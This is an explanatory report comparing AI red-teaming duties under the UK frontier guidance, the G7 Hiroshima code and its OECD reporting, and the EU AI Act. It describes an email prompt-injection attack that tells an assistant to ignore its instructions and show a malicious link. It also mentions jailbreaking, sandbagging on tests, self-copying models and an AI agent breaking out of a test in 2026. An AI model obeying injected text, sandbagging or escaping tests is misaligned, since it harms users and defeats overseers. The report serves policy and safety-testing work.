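# AI red-teaming frameworks that do not fit together, and what the mismatch costs organisations

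## What AI red-teaming is and what it means for two frameworks to interoperate

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system as an adversary would, to find its flaws, the ways people could misuse it and the harmful things it can do. Developers do it before they release a model, and governments, international bodies and standards groups now tell them to, each in its own document. A company that operates in several countries may therefore have to red-team the same system several times. Whether the repeat tests are a waste or a useful second look depends on what the documents require and what a red-team test can establish.

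*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scammer could attack an assistant that summarises a user's emails with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The scammer sends the user an email containing hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. This can work because language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. A red team takes the scammer's role, writing and sending such emails and recording which ones work.

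### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that probed the security of classified systems. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool a classifier. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

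A computer-security red team usually succeeds by gaining access it should not have. Success is much less obvious with a chatbot. A slur, a recipe for a poison or false legal advice might each count, depending on who commissioned the test. Testers settle this in advance with a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses, and the people and circumstances that could expose them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares choosing a threat model to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears con artists gives it personnel files. If the team with lockpicks fails to get in, the bank learns very little about whether a con artist could.

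### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions, so it can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming is different from benchmarking. Their team once connected a language model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a voice scam. In practice, the two activities overlap. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools and resources found that some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a ready-made list of attack prompts and compute the share that succeed, which is close to a benchmark. Others, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, provide software for running tests and leave testers to design them.

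Penetration testing is narrower than red-teaming. In one definition from the *penetration testing* entry of NIST, the US standards agency, assessors working under specific constraints try to get past a system's security features. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions, so the exercise targets staff and procedures as well as software.

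An audit checks something against set criteria. Security specialists have long warned against treating red-teaming as an audit, because people who expect to be judged share less about their weaknesses. A law that requires red-team results as proof of compliance gives people the same reason to share less.

In its summary of a December 2024 workshop, CSET noted that red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot show that none does. If testers in one country make the email assistant leak a password, the same version of the assistant has that flaw everywhere. If they find nothing, the result shows only that those testers, following their instructions, found no flaw in two weeks. Companies want to reuse this second kind of result, but it transfers less well than the discovery of a flaw.

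### How practice diverged

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey of red-teaming practice. It examines six publicly documented exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and on Claude 2, and the DEF CON event. It also classifies 104 research papers. The models are now several generations old, so the study is best read as a record of past practice.

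Threat models ranged from national security risks to any kind of "harmful" behaviour, and the vaguer ones were more common. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody defends, such as leaking private data. The version of the model under test also varied. Some testers had the version the public would use, while some experts had one without safety guardrails.

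Testers differed even more. Hired crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Time limits shaped the findings, as some crowdworkers kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Testers found problems in every exercise, and none ended in a decision not to release the model, though this last result is weak evidence because companies seldom publish reports about models they shelve. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed these problems.

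Most of this is still true. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed that the field still had no best practices. They also said that red-teaming was being confused with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public accounts of third-party audits remain inconsistent across developers and even within one developer. It also cites analyses that found the quality of these accounts had declined.

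Researchers disagree about the remedy. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the parties agree scope and rules, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming and adopt its rules of engagement and its procedures for disclosing flaws. Their opponents think AI differs enough from ordinary software that this would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument when the target is a product like the email assistant, because an attacker does not care which component fails. Their approach has less to offer on questions such as how a chatbot affects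 a distressed teenager.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions vary along thirteen dimensions. They then rewrote instruction sheets from five real exercises into 45 versions. One AI attacker followed all 45 against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Changing the risk named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

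The figures on examples and definitions are less certain, because each came with a particular instruction sheet and something else in the sheet may have caused the effect. The effect of the named risk is more certain, because the experimenters varied it directly. Two regulators who word their instructions differently should expect different numbers from the same model.

### Four kinds of framework

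The documents that call for red-teaming differ in who writes them and in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

| Kind | Who writes it | What happens if an organisation ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and agencies acting under their authority | A regulator or court can impose fines or orders | EU AI Act |
| Voluntary code | Governments, companies or both, for companies to adopt | No legal penalty, though possibly some embarrassment | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct |
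| Official guidance | A government agency or institute | Nothing directly | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Technical standard | Expert committees under a standards body | Nothing, unless a law or contract cites it | The ISO/IEC draft on red-teaming |

The rows overlap. A government department can make guidance a condition of its contracts, and a supplier that ignores it then loses the sale. A European harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to meet the law, while one that does not must prove compliance some other way.

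### What it means to reuse a test

Writers on AI policy use "interoperability" loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treats harmonisation as effectively the same concept. The definition from the UN's Policy Network on AI, which appears in Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance*, also includes stakeholders' activities and agreed ways to communicate. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024), a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, mentions the more practical measure of whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with others.

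A stricter version of that measure works best for red-teaming. Two frameworks interoperate when evidence produced for one can be used for the other without repeating the test. Frameworks whose rules overlap almost completely can still fail to meet this standard.

Suppose the email assistant is sold in countries A and B. Under A's framework, an outside team spends two weeks sending it emails with hidden instructions, then writes a report. B's framework also requires evidence that the assistant resists such emails. If B's authority accepts the report and asks the company to test only what A's team left out, the two frameworks interoperate for that risk.

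Harmonisation would mean that A and B adopt the same rules, perhaps word for word. Even then, B's authority could insist that a laboratory in B send the emails, and the company would face two tests under the same rules. Conversely, the same report can satisfy two differently worded rules.

A crosswalk is a table that pairs A's provision on hidden instructions with the matching provision in B. The company can use it to see that its report is probably relevant in B, but the crosswalk does not oblige anybody in B to read the report. Crosswalks can also make frameworks look more compatible than they are, because vague provisions nearly always match. Howell and Ifayemi mapped the documentation requirements of eight frameworks and found no significant conflicts yet, but largely because those frameworks gave so little detail about what the documents should contain.

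Under mutual recognition, the authorities in A and B agree to accept tests carried out under each other's rules. B's authority then accepts the report of A's two-week test even if B's rules require three weeks and a different team. The OECD lists this among 11 mechanisms for cooperation between regulators in *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation*. In 2013, its *International Regulatory Co-operation* had already described a shift from complete harmonisation towards such flexible options. Some financial regulators already accept one another's red-team tests. Such an agreement is the firmest route to interoperability, but B could also decide on its own to accept A's reports.

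None of these arrangements helps if the evidence is about something other than what its user needs to know. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates, the shares of attacks that succeed, can be meaningfully compared. The quantity each test tries to estimate depends on how the testers combine repeated attempts and on the three parts of the threat model: the criteria for a successful attack, the range of goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. A comparison is sound if it makes sense to compare the two underlying quantities and each test measures its own quantity accurately. Red-teaming studies quite often make unsound comparisons, similar to comparing a two-year survival rate for one drug with a three-year rate for another.

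For the email assistant, the gap could be large. Suppose A's team tries each hidden instruction once and 2% succeed, while B's framework counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in 50 tries. If every attack has the same 2% chance on each independent try, B's figure would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and both figures would be correct. A full log of emails and responses would at least let B's authority judge each response by its own criteria, which it couldn't do with only a percentage.

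Reuse is not always desirable either. Howell and Ifayemi warn that seeking interoperability can lead to the lowest common denominator. If B's testers would have used different methods from A's, skipping the second test also means missing whatever they would have found.

### Six questions for comparing two frameworks

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues ended their 2024 study with a bank of questions for people planning a single red-teaming exercise. Those questions also work for comparing any two frameworks, with some adaptation and an added question about acceptance.

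1. **What counts as red-teaming?** One framework may be satisfied by a fixed list of attack prompts where another requires people who adapt as they go. Some practitioners do not think an adversary is necessary at all.
2. **Which organisations and models does it cover?** A duty on the developer of a language model may not reach the company that builds an email assistant on top of it. Size or capability thresholds can put a model inside one framework and outside another.
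3. **Which risks must the test address?** A report on hidden instructions is no use to an authority that wants to know about biological weapons.
4. **Who tests, and with what access?** The testers may be the developer's staff or external evaluators. They may have only the public chat window, or a version with the guardrails off, or the model's internal parameters.
5. **What must they report, and to whom?** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lays out a range for public disclosure that runs from nothing at all to detailed, continuing reports. A confidential report to A's regulator may be one that the company cannot legally hand to B's.
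6. **Does anyone else accept the result?** Somebody in B needs both the authority to accept a test from A and a reason to trust it. For a voluntary code there may be no such person, because no one is in charge of checking compliance.

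## The UK's frontier AI guidance and the G7 Hiroshima code, read side by side

In October 2023, within days of each other, the UK government and the G7 published voluntary texts on how developers should test their most advanced AI. The UK text accompanied the AI Safety Summit, which the country hosted on 1 and 2 November. The G7 text came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the group had launched at its summit in Japan that May. No law prevented a developer from following both, so they make an easy first case. If red-team evidence produced for one cannot be used for the other, such evidence is unlikely to transfer between laws that carry fines.

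### The British menu

Before the summit, the UK government asked frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was a companion for people reading those policies. It describes nine processes. The second is model evaluations and red-teaming, and others include protecting a model from theft and auditing its training data. The government offered them as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and warned readers not to treat them as "government policy that must be enacted".

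Model evaluations, such as benchmarks, produce "quantitative, easily replicable measurements" of a model's capabilities and other traits. Red-teaming means observing a system "from the perspective of an adversary" to understand how that adversary could compromise or misuse it.

The government makes very little use of this distinction in the rest of the chapter. It never specifies which risks need adversarial testing and which need only a scored test. Its advice on outside testers refers almost entirely to "model evaluations" and mentions a red team only as an example, so a developer could follow much of the chapter using benchmarks alone.

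The chapter has four categories of practice: testing for several sources of risk, testing at several points in a model's life, letting independent outsiders test, and supporting the science of evaluation. The government included the last category because many properties of models had no accepted test, and nobody knew how well existing tests predicted behaviour.

There are also four sources of risk. Dangerous capabilities include writing code that exploits software flaws, lying effectively, and helping someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Lack of controllability means a model tends to use its abilities in ways that neither users nor developers want, for instance by copying itself onto other computers. Societal harms include bias and discrimination, which the government concedes people define differently in different contexts. System security covers attacks on the model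 itself, such as stealing it or poisoning its training data.

Before a model exists, developers test earlier or similar models to track the growth of dangerous abilities as models get larger. They test the new model at set checkpoints during training and may pause if the results are bad. They test most extensively between training and release, and how intensively depends on how capable and novel the model is and how many people it will affect. After release, they repeat the tests at regular intervals and whenever a major update makes the earlier results obsolete. Companies that build on the model also test it for their own setting, so the maker of an email assistant would not rely only on the language model's developer.

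The terms for external evaluators are the most useful part of the document. Evaluators should be independent and expert, and developers should give them:

- enough time, and more of it as models become riskier or harder to assess
- the means to fine-tune the model, which is to train it further on new material
- a version without safety mitigations
- related models that differ in size or training, along with internal metrics
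- every component of the released system where possible, including moderation filters and plug-ins
- permission to share and discuss their results, except for trade secrets and dangerous details

Anyone who steals a model can retrain it, so evaluators who cannot fine-tune it will underestimate the harm a thief could do. Testing without safeguards shows what a user would get after bypassing them. To prevent leaks during testing, the UK government suggests that evaluators work through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. Terms like these would have removed much of the variation in access that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in past exercises.

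The UK government wants developers to report complete information to "relevant government authorities" and a more general version to the public. The complete version would cover the time and resources spent on testing, the evaluators' expertise and independence, their level of access and the known limits of their methods. A second authority would need these details to decide whether somebody else's test covers what it needs to know. The definition of a relevant authority includes intergovernmental organisations, although in 2023 governments had not settled which body that would be.

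The government also advises companies to define their risk thresholds so precisely that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has crossed one. If companies could do this, a regulator in one country could check a finding from another without repeating the test. The government doubted that they could do so for every risk, given the state of the science.

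### The G7's eleven actions

The Hiroshima process produced two linked texts, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies have used the process, explains that the principles apply to everyone who designs, builds, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code gives developers more detailed guidance through eleven actions, four of which relate to red-teaming.

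Action 1 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers testing. Developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", combining methods "such as red-teaming". They should test in secure environments, at several checkpoints and above all before release, and document what they do. While designing the tests, they commit to pay attention to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

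- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including a model's control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harms to individuals and society, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
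- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

Under Action 2, developers should keep watching for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and the G7 encourages them to let outsiders report flaws through bounties, contests or prizes. Under Action 3, they should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including the results of the red-teaming they used to judge whether the system was ready to leave development.

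Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and to use them where appropriate, including for their testing methods. This could make their tests comparable. But the code uses the word "interoperable" only once, and there it is encouraging labels that help users tell AI-generated content from other content, not discussing tests.

The G7 also states near the start of the code that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ways". The leaders intended the code for developers to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. They did not explain anywhere in the code what should happen when two countries implement the same action differently.

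### One test for both texts

| Question | UK guidance | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as red-teaming? | Taking "the perspective of an adversary" | No definition; one of several "methods for evaluations" |
| Which organisations and models does it cover? | Developers of models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models" | Developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including academic and public bodies |
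| Which risks must the test address? | Four sources of risk, with examples | Seven kinds of risk, "as appropriate" |
| Who tests, and with what access? | Developers and external evaluators, with detailed terms on access and time | "Internal and independent external" testers; no terms on access or time |
| What must they report, and to whom? | Complete information to government, a general version to the public | Public reports that include "the results of red-teaming"; wider sharing "as appropriate" |
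| Does anyone else accept the result? | No provision | No provision |

Suppose an outside team spends two months testing an unreleased model, with its safeguards switched off, to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The UK guidance and the G7 code both list biological weapons as a risk, and both favour outside testers and testing before release. The developer can therefore use the same work for both, as it can with tests for hacking ability, self-copying and bias.

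Some risks appear in only one text. The UK's examples include chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure or disinformation. The G7's list includes a model's ability to lie or manipulate only where that produces disinformation, and it has no general entry for models that act against the wishes of their users and developers. The G7 code covers attacks on the model itself under a separate action on security, which does not mention red-teaming. Both texts leave developers free to test for more, so these gaps are not conflicts.

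The G7's list includes models that train other models, which the UK's examples leave out. A developer that had tested only for the UK's examples would have had nothing to report on the subject. This gap has become more important since 2023. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the directors of the UK's testing body warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". Burnham read the passage to MPs on 30 November 2026, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

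The texts differ more on publication. If a red team finds an email that reliably makes an assistant leak passwords, under the UK guidance the developer gives the government the full details and normally leaves them out of the public report, because attackers could use them. Under action 3 of the Hiroshima code, the developer publishes the results of the red-teaming. Action 3 has no exception for dangerous details, but the G7 does not define "results", so a developer could reasonably publish the finding without the email. A developer can therefore shorten its full UK report for Hiroshima, but a public summary lacks the details needed to write the UK report.

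The Hiroshima code does not define red-teaming, so a developer could run a ready-made set of attack prompts and call it that. In British terms this would be closer to a model evaluation, but the UK government wants evaluations too and does not insist that someone play the attacker for any particular risk. The label would matter only if a law or contract required red-teaming by name.

By the strict measure, the two texts interoperate quite well for the risks they share. That is easy to achieve, because neither text gives anyone the job of accepting or rejecting a result. By contrast, a developer that also sells in the EU has a regulator to satisfy, even if it has signed the EU's code of practice. The harder test for the UK and Hiroshima texts is what happened when somebody tried to use the results.

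### The UK tests by agreement

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a national institute for testing AI shortly before the 2023 summit. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI had agreed there to "deepen access" to their frontier models. The summit did not aim for binding regulation, and Sunak argued that governments should fully understand AI before rushing to regulate it. Companies also shared their policies at the government's request. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, part of its response, used the heading from the UK's list and stressed that reliable evaluations were still difficult to build.

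The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and no law requires companies to give it their models, so it works by agreement. It has also tested models jointly with institutes abroad. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's August 2024 agreements with the British and American institutes as "voluntary". OpenAI says it uses work with the institutes and private laboratories as "an additional layer of validation for key risks", and reports outside testers' findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant".

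Under this arrangement, a company can be franker with a research partner than it would be with an inspector. But the institute has to negotiate the 2023 guidance's terms on testing time, fine-tuning and versions without safeguards, and a company can offer less access to its next model, or none. A test by the institute also does not give the company a legal clearance to show to a regulator elsewhere.

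Ministers could change this with a bill, but in late 2026 they were in no hurry. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason was that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. That argument is only about where companies build models. If he is right, people in Britain use models built abroad, and the government depends even more on foreign developers' willingness to let it test them.

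*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles on AI to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. On 30 November he told MPs that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, which is larger than the G7 and includes China and India. It plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

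This order is defensible, because a British law written first would add another set of definitions for companies to satisfy, and ministers might later have to rewrite it to fit an international agreement. In the meantime, though, the institute cannot compel anyone, and an agreement on principles may not be detailed enough to make tests reusable. The Hiroshima code is the best evidence so far of what happens when principles come first.

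### Hiroshima becomes a questionnaire

The G7 published its code with no way to check whether companies followed it. In 2024, it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor voluntary use of the code (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched a reporting framework in February 2025. At the launch, the OECD (2025) promised that companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risks.

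The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections. Red-teaming appears by name in two questions. One asks organisations to describe how they conduct "testing (e.g., red-teaming)" before a system leaves development. The other asks which kinds of information their public documents contain, and lists "results of red-teaming or other testing" as an option.

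The OECD's question about published test results is looser than the code. In action 3, the G7 asked developers to publish their red-teaming results. The OECD asks whether they have published results from red-teaming or some other test, and a company can answer without giving any. Other questions cover outside expertise, secure environments and the use of metrics, but none covers how long the testers had, which version of the model they attacked or what they counted as success. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that comparing two attack success rates means little without knowing what each set of testers counted as success.

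Published totals for the first round vary because people counted at different times. The OECD had 19 reports at the beginning of May 2025, 20 when it analysed them that September, and 24 by late November, when Bogen and colleagues counted them. One more arrived in December, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the total as 25. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as a Korean school and several very small firms.

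The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, found that many organisations used red-teaming and similar adversarial methods, often with help from AI tools. Larger technology companies concentrated on risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD's earlier review of the first 19 reports, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, also noted some purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together. Companies that sell to other businesses often told their clients about risks and limitations privately.

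The reports established that red-teaming was common but gave much less information about what it found. The OECD conceded that comparability was "sometimes limited", and participants wanted a shared glossary so that everyone would read the questions the same way. Bogen and colleagues reported more bluntly that organisations described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether the programmes worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

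The reports differed in scope. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten combined that with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

OpenAI and Anthropic both build frontier models, and the OECD dates both of their first reports 15 April 2025, but their answers on testing before release differ widely in detail. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs. Before launching GPT-4o, it had worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They had several months with versions of the model at different stages of training and safety work. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to a section of the company's website.

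Anthropic stated elsewhere in the report that its public documents contained everything on the OECD's list, including red-teaming results, so its less detailed answer does not mean that it tested less. Pointing to one page is also a sensible way for a company to serve several frameworks at once, because it avoids the repeated work that fragmentation causes. But anyone comparing companies then has to find and interpret each company's own documents, which may change after the OECD has published the report. Even OpenAI's fuller answer has no success rate or list of flaws, and readers must go to the company's technical documentation for those.

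According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of its answers, although the OECD can remove an organisation from its list if the report turns out to be false.

The OECD also attaches a disclaimer to its list of published reports saying that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". Bogen and colleagues say one of the framework's aims is to prevent duplicated effort. A company can copy paragraphs from its Hiroshima report into a submission to a national regulator, but under that disclaimer it cannot present the report as proof that it has met the regulator's rules.

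### What the looseness bought

Supporters of the code can point out that governments in 57 countries have joined the group that supports the Hiroshima process, compared with the seven that wrote the code. The organisations that have submitted reports include cloud providers, telecoms operators, start-ups and consultancies, and Bogen and colleagues argue that a uniform template would have been irrelevant or misleading for some of them. Several participants told the OECD that writing their reports had helped them sort out who was responsible for what. The G7 also presented the code as something to follow until governments produced fuller rules, so it may be unfair to judge it as one of those rules.

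Critics can point to the same reports, from which a customer choosing between two AI suppliers, or an authority deciding whether to trust a test done abroad, learns that a red team exists but little about what it found. This is hard to fix because, according to Bogen and colleagues, companies with strong practices gain little reputation from reports that outsiders cannot compare, while companies with weaker ones may resist any format that would expose them. Participants also strongly objected to ranking the reports, and told the OECD that rankings could punish honesty and discourage people from taking part.

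The evidence that the G7 accepted vague results in return for wide participation is weaker than it looks, although both sides tend to assume it did. Joining a group of supportive governments commits a country to very little. Of the 17 organisations that helped to design the questionnaire, fewer than half filled it in. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that the open format could discourage companies, because they had to work out what to include and how to present it. Small firms found this hardest. A more definite questionnaire might therefore have attracted more and better reports.

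Version 2.0 is a partial trial of that idea. The OECD (2026) launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Its format is simpler and more structured, and it separates model developers, application developers and deployers so each answers the questions relevant to its role. Under the first version, the maker of an email assistant had to answer questions about training data that only its supplier could answer properly. The new version also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to testing tools in an OECD catalogue, so readers could at least see when two companies have used the same tool.

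These changes meet several of the participants' requests but do less to improve evidence. Bogen and colleagues had recommended quantitative measurements, a minimum set of expected details and a clear statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. The OECD mentions none of these in its announcement and still does not verify what companies submit.

Participation has grown, though less than the launch suggested. More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis. By late November, the OECD listed 35 reports from 2026, compared with 25 from 2025. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had reported, and Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were still missing. No UK-based organisation is listed for either year, although the UK belongs to the G7 and helped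 write the code. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency when the new version appeared, so French promotion may explain the growth just as well as the clearer format does.

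## The EU's binding duty to carry out adversarial testing

EU law requires developers of frontier models to carry out adversarial testing. The duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who neglect it. The Commission therefore has to decide whether a developer's tests are good enough, a job nobody has under the UK guidance or the Hiroshima code.

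### Which models the duty covers

Article 55 covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can perform many different tasks, their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they could cause harm across the whole EU market. A provider based outside the EU has the same duty if it places its model on that market.

Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the law also has a simpler trigger. Under Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino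 and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites critics who think companies can game such thresholds.

The duty would not normally apply to the maker of an email assistant, but it might apply to the supplier of the underlying language model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. That exclusion became important in 2026, when an AI agent broke out of a test and attacked another company.

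*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act obliges providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not define adversarial testing, though an annex on documentation gives red-teaming as an example. Lawmakers were optimistic in requiring standardised protocols, because the field had no agreed best practices.

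### How the code of practice fills in the duty

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) spells out Article 55 in a chapter on safety and security, with ten commitments and numbered measures under each. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

A provider that signs the code begins by identifying its model's risks. Under Measure 2.1, four are always on the list:

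- **Weapons:** helping someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident
- **Loss of control:** humans becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for further risks, such as those to privacy or critical infrastructure, and write scenarios for each one (Measure 2.2). The UK's examples from 2023 largely overlap with the four fixed risks.

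Measure 3.2 calls for "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of each risk, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It lists red-teaming only as an example of a suitable method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Appendix 3.3 is stricter. If a provider's case for release depends on its safeguards, the provider must test them "under adversarial pressure", such as by retraining the model or jailbreaking it (using prompts that get it to ignore its restrictions). A provider that relies on a filter to block questions about pathogens must therefore have someone try to get past it.

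Samwald and colleagues set three standards of rigour in Appendix 3.1: results must be accurate within the test, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it has detected the test.

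Appendix 3.4 covers the testers' qualifications and working conditions. Testers would typically have a doctorate or three years of relevant work. They get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with technical details such as its written reasoning. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time for most risks and methods, far longer than crowdworkers had in some earlier exercises.

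Lighter tests continue throughout development (Measure 1.2), but the provider must complete the full process before release and repeat it before releasing a significant change to the model. For its most capable models, the provider must also update its report every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed (Measure 7.6). A major improvement in testing methods may also be a reason to update the report. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a test that was good enough last year may no longer be, whichever authority it was for.

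### When outsiders must test

Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test the model as well as the provider's own staff. There are two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process, or that was on the market before the code appeared. To use it, a company must show that the new model:

- scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk
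- raises no materially different risk scenarios
- has no known differences that would materially increase the risk

This suits a smaller version of an existing model, but it also means that benchmark scores partly determine whether an outside red team tests the model.

The other exception is for a provider that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It can then go ahead without external testers, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because the field has few expert testers, but providers could exploit it by offering terms that no good tester would accept.

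Measure 3.5 requires providers to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. It also may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when a finding would help attackers.

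### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

By the time it releases a model, the provider must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It can be up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith (Measure 7.7). Measure 7.2 covers the provider's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Measure 7.3 covers the evidence, including:

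- all evaluation results that help explain the risks
- how the testers ran and scored each test, and how they drew out the model's abilities
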